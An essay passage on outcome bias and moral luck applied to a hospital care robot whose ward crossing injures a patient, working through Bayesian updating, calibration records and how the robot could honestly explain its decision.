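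The two studies may be compatible. "We were losing time" is a practical reason, and the students may not have regarded it as a value that justified the danger. The care robot can cite a norm, since it crossed the ward to avoid intruding on people's privacy. However, citing a norm doesn't show that the robot judged the risk correctly, so a good justification could restore people's trust even in robots whose estimates are badly wrong.

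None of these experiments shows whether telling people the estimate would reduce blame. Everyone was given the same estimates, 8% for the heart patients and 20% for the fertiliser, so there was no comparison group without them. A direct test would tell some people the care robot's 2% estimate before the trip, some only afterwards and some not at all, and vary whether the patient gets hurt. Another useful group would also see how accurate the robot's earlier estimates had been.

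### Should the result count at all?

Baron and Hershey think it is a mistake to let results influence how we judge a decision when we already know everything the decider knew. Many people would feel that this leaves something out, since it would be strange to tell a patient whom the care robot knocked over that "it was a good decision." Philosophers discuss this problem as moral luck, the idea that people can deserve more or less blame because of things they don't control.

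Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel opened the modern debate about moral luck in 1976. Nagel began with the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't judge people for what they can't control. He then considered two drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement. One hits a pedestrian, and the other hits no one because the pavement is empty. Only luck separates them, but we blame the first driver far more, and the law punishes that driver more harshly. Nagel thought we could give up neither the principle nor the judgement, and he left the conflict unresolved.

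Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't, and we would think less of him if he got over it too easily. Williams called this agent-regret, and took it as a sign that our relation to what we have done depends on more than whether we were at fault.

Critics have tried to explain these reactions without appealing to luck. Norvin Richards argued that we rarely know how careless a driver was, and that an accident is evidence of carelessness. Michael Zimmerman argued that the two drunk drivers are equally blameworthy, although the unlucky one is to blame for more things, including a death.

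A robot presumably feels no regret, and Stuart and Kneer note that most philosophers think it absurd to blame one. But the hospital can owe the patient an apology, treatment and compensation even if the robot's choice was right, and that part of Williams's point still holds. That doesn't mean the hospital should change the robot's severities. If it raised the severity of injury after every accident and lowered it after every month without one, the robot's priorities would depend on luck.

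There are also practical reasons to judge by results. Baron and Hershey, who criticize outcome bias, accept that it often makes sense to punish worse consequences more severely, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew and a simple rule sets a clearer precedent. A robot's logs weaken the first reason by recording what it knew, but making a hospital pay for injuries provides another. If the hospital pays 100 for every injury, it will pay an average of 2 for each crossing of the ward, which equals the ward's injury bar. This gives the hospital the right incentive without anyone checking the robot's estimates. On any one crossing, though, it pays either 100 or nothing, and neither amount shows whether the robot chose well.

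### When a bad result is evidence

Richards's point about clues matters most for robots, and it holds even if luck should never affect blame. Baron and Hershey deliberately excluded such clues from their experiments by telling participants exactly what the decider knew. Participants could take the 8% in the story as fact, but the care robot's 2% comes from a model that may be wrong.

Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the 2% is right, and gives a 10% chance to a true risk of 30%. Then the robot injures someone on its first crossing. An injury is 15 times more likely if the risk is 30%, so by Bayes' rule

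$$P(\text{estimate wrong}\mid\text{injury})=\frac{0.1\times0.30}{0.1\times0.30+0.9\times0.02}=\frac{0.030}{0.048}=62.5\%.$$

She now thinks the estimate was probably wrong, and she isn't biased. Averaged over the two possibilities she considers, the chance of injury on the next crossing has risen from 4.8% to 19.5%.

The 4.8% was already above the 3.1% at which the private rooms become the better route under the robot's own severities. So if this observer trusts the figures for the other routes, she would have preferred the rooms even before the accident. Telling her the estimate in advance could have revealed that she disagreed with the robot.

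Once she has seen which route the robot took and on what estimate, whether somebody fell gives her no further evidence about the severities it assigns to injury and privacy violations. Baron and Hershey make this point about decision makers in general. She may well think that 100 is too low for an injury, but she should not base that judgment on the accident.

If the robot repeats the 2%, she will stay at 62.5%, because it would have given the same figure whether that figure was right or wrong. The MSX won't help either, because it compares privacy with injury using bars that the software calculated from the 2% she doubts.

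### A record made before the trip

Addressing her doubt requires a record of how often such estimates were right and proof that the robot made this one before it set off.

The second requirement is easy to overlook when a robot keeps learning. Suppose it updates its estimate of the injury risk in the ward after each crossing, with a learning rate of 0.1. The injury raises the estimate from 2% to $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times1=11.8\%$. If the software draws the reward bars after the accident, the ward has a penalty of 11.8 against 3.1 for the private rooms, and the robot seems to have gone against its own values. The same confusion would arise if an engineer corrected the model before anyone asked for an explanation. The robot therefore has to save its component values, with the time, when it decides.

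A saved estimate also protects against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. The staff who approved the robot may sincerely remember worrying about the ward, even if they did not. Outcome bias would remain, since the students in the heart case showed it even though they could see the odds.

The history should show whether the robot's estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. The table shows how much a record of harmless crossings before the accident would change the observer's conclusion. In the last column, her alternative is a true risk of 4% instead of 30%. All the figures assume that one crossing doesn't affect the next.

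| Harmless crossings before the injury | Chance the estimate is wrong, if the alternative is 30% | Chance the estimate is wrong, if the alternative is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 2.7% |

A short record of crossings is enough to rule out a huge error in the robot's risk estimate. Eight harmless crossings almost exactly offset the evidence from one injury that the risk is 30%, and after twenty the observer can be confident that it isn't. But a short record does little to rule out a risk of 4%, which would also make the ward the wrong choice.

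Detecting a small error in the robot's risk estimate takes a lot of data. If the robot had injured 23 people on 1,000 crossings, its 2% estimate would look about right, but the true risk could still plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.4%, which includes the 3.1% at which the robot should change its route. No hospital would allow that many injuries to check the estimate. Engineers can learn faster from more common events. If the robot also predicts a close pass on 20% of crossings, a hundred crossings should include about 20, and a large error would show up within weeks. This tests the robot's predictions of how people move, but not its estimate of how often a bump injures someone.

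A robot's track record can also make its risk estimates look better than they are. If busy mornings are riskier than nights, a robot that always predicts the average risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but wrong every time, so the record should separate mornings from nights. Crossings from before a software update, or from a different ward, may be weak evidence about the current crossing.

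A robot that picks the route with the lowest estimated risk will also tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose two routes both have a true risk of 2%, and the robot's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The estimates are right on average, but the lower of the two is 1% three times out of four, so the average estimate for the routes the robot takes is 1.5%. The history therefore has to compare estimates with results for the routes the robot chose, because a test on routes picked at random would not reveal this bias.

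### Explaining the injury on the ward

In the care robot example, a patient ends up on the floor after the robot chooses the ward. According to the MSX, the robot chose the ward because protecting privacy outweighed the extra risk of injury. This explanation is true, and citing a norm may help. But the patient bore that risk to protect the privacy of people in other rooms. Students in the mission study thought a guide was less benevolent when the reason it gave was a goal they shared, so the patient seems unlikely to be more forgiving.

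A fuller explanation would add the saved estimate and its history. With an invented record, it might go like this:

> I crossed the ward and you got hurt. Before I set off, I recorded a 2% chance of injuring someone, compared with 0.1% if I went through the private rooms. I took that risk because going through the rooms would certainly have intruded on other patients. I had already crossed this ward 200 times on the same estimate, and I injured someone on four of those trips.

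This lets her object that four injuries were already too many, that a patient's safety should count for more than other people's privacy, or that nobody asked her. She doesn't have to agree that the decision was good, and she can still judge the robot by what happened to her, as the evidence on outcome bias suggests she probably will.

The history might also show that the robot's estimate was wrong. If 12 of the 200 crossings had injured someone, the real risk would be closer to 6% than 2%. At 6%, the expected severity is 6 for the ward and 3.1 for the private rooms, so by its own severities the robot should have gone through the rooms. The MSX would still show privacy outweighing injury, because the software would still use the 2% estimate. In this case, the accurate explanation would be an admission that the robot underestimated the danger. Admitting error was the kind of explanation that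 did most to restore the students' trust.
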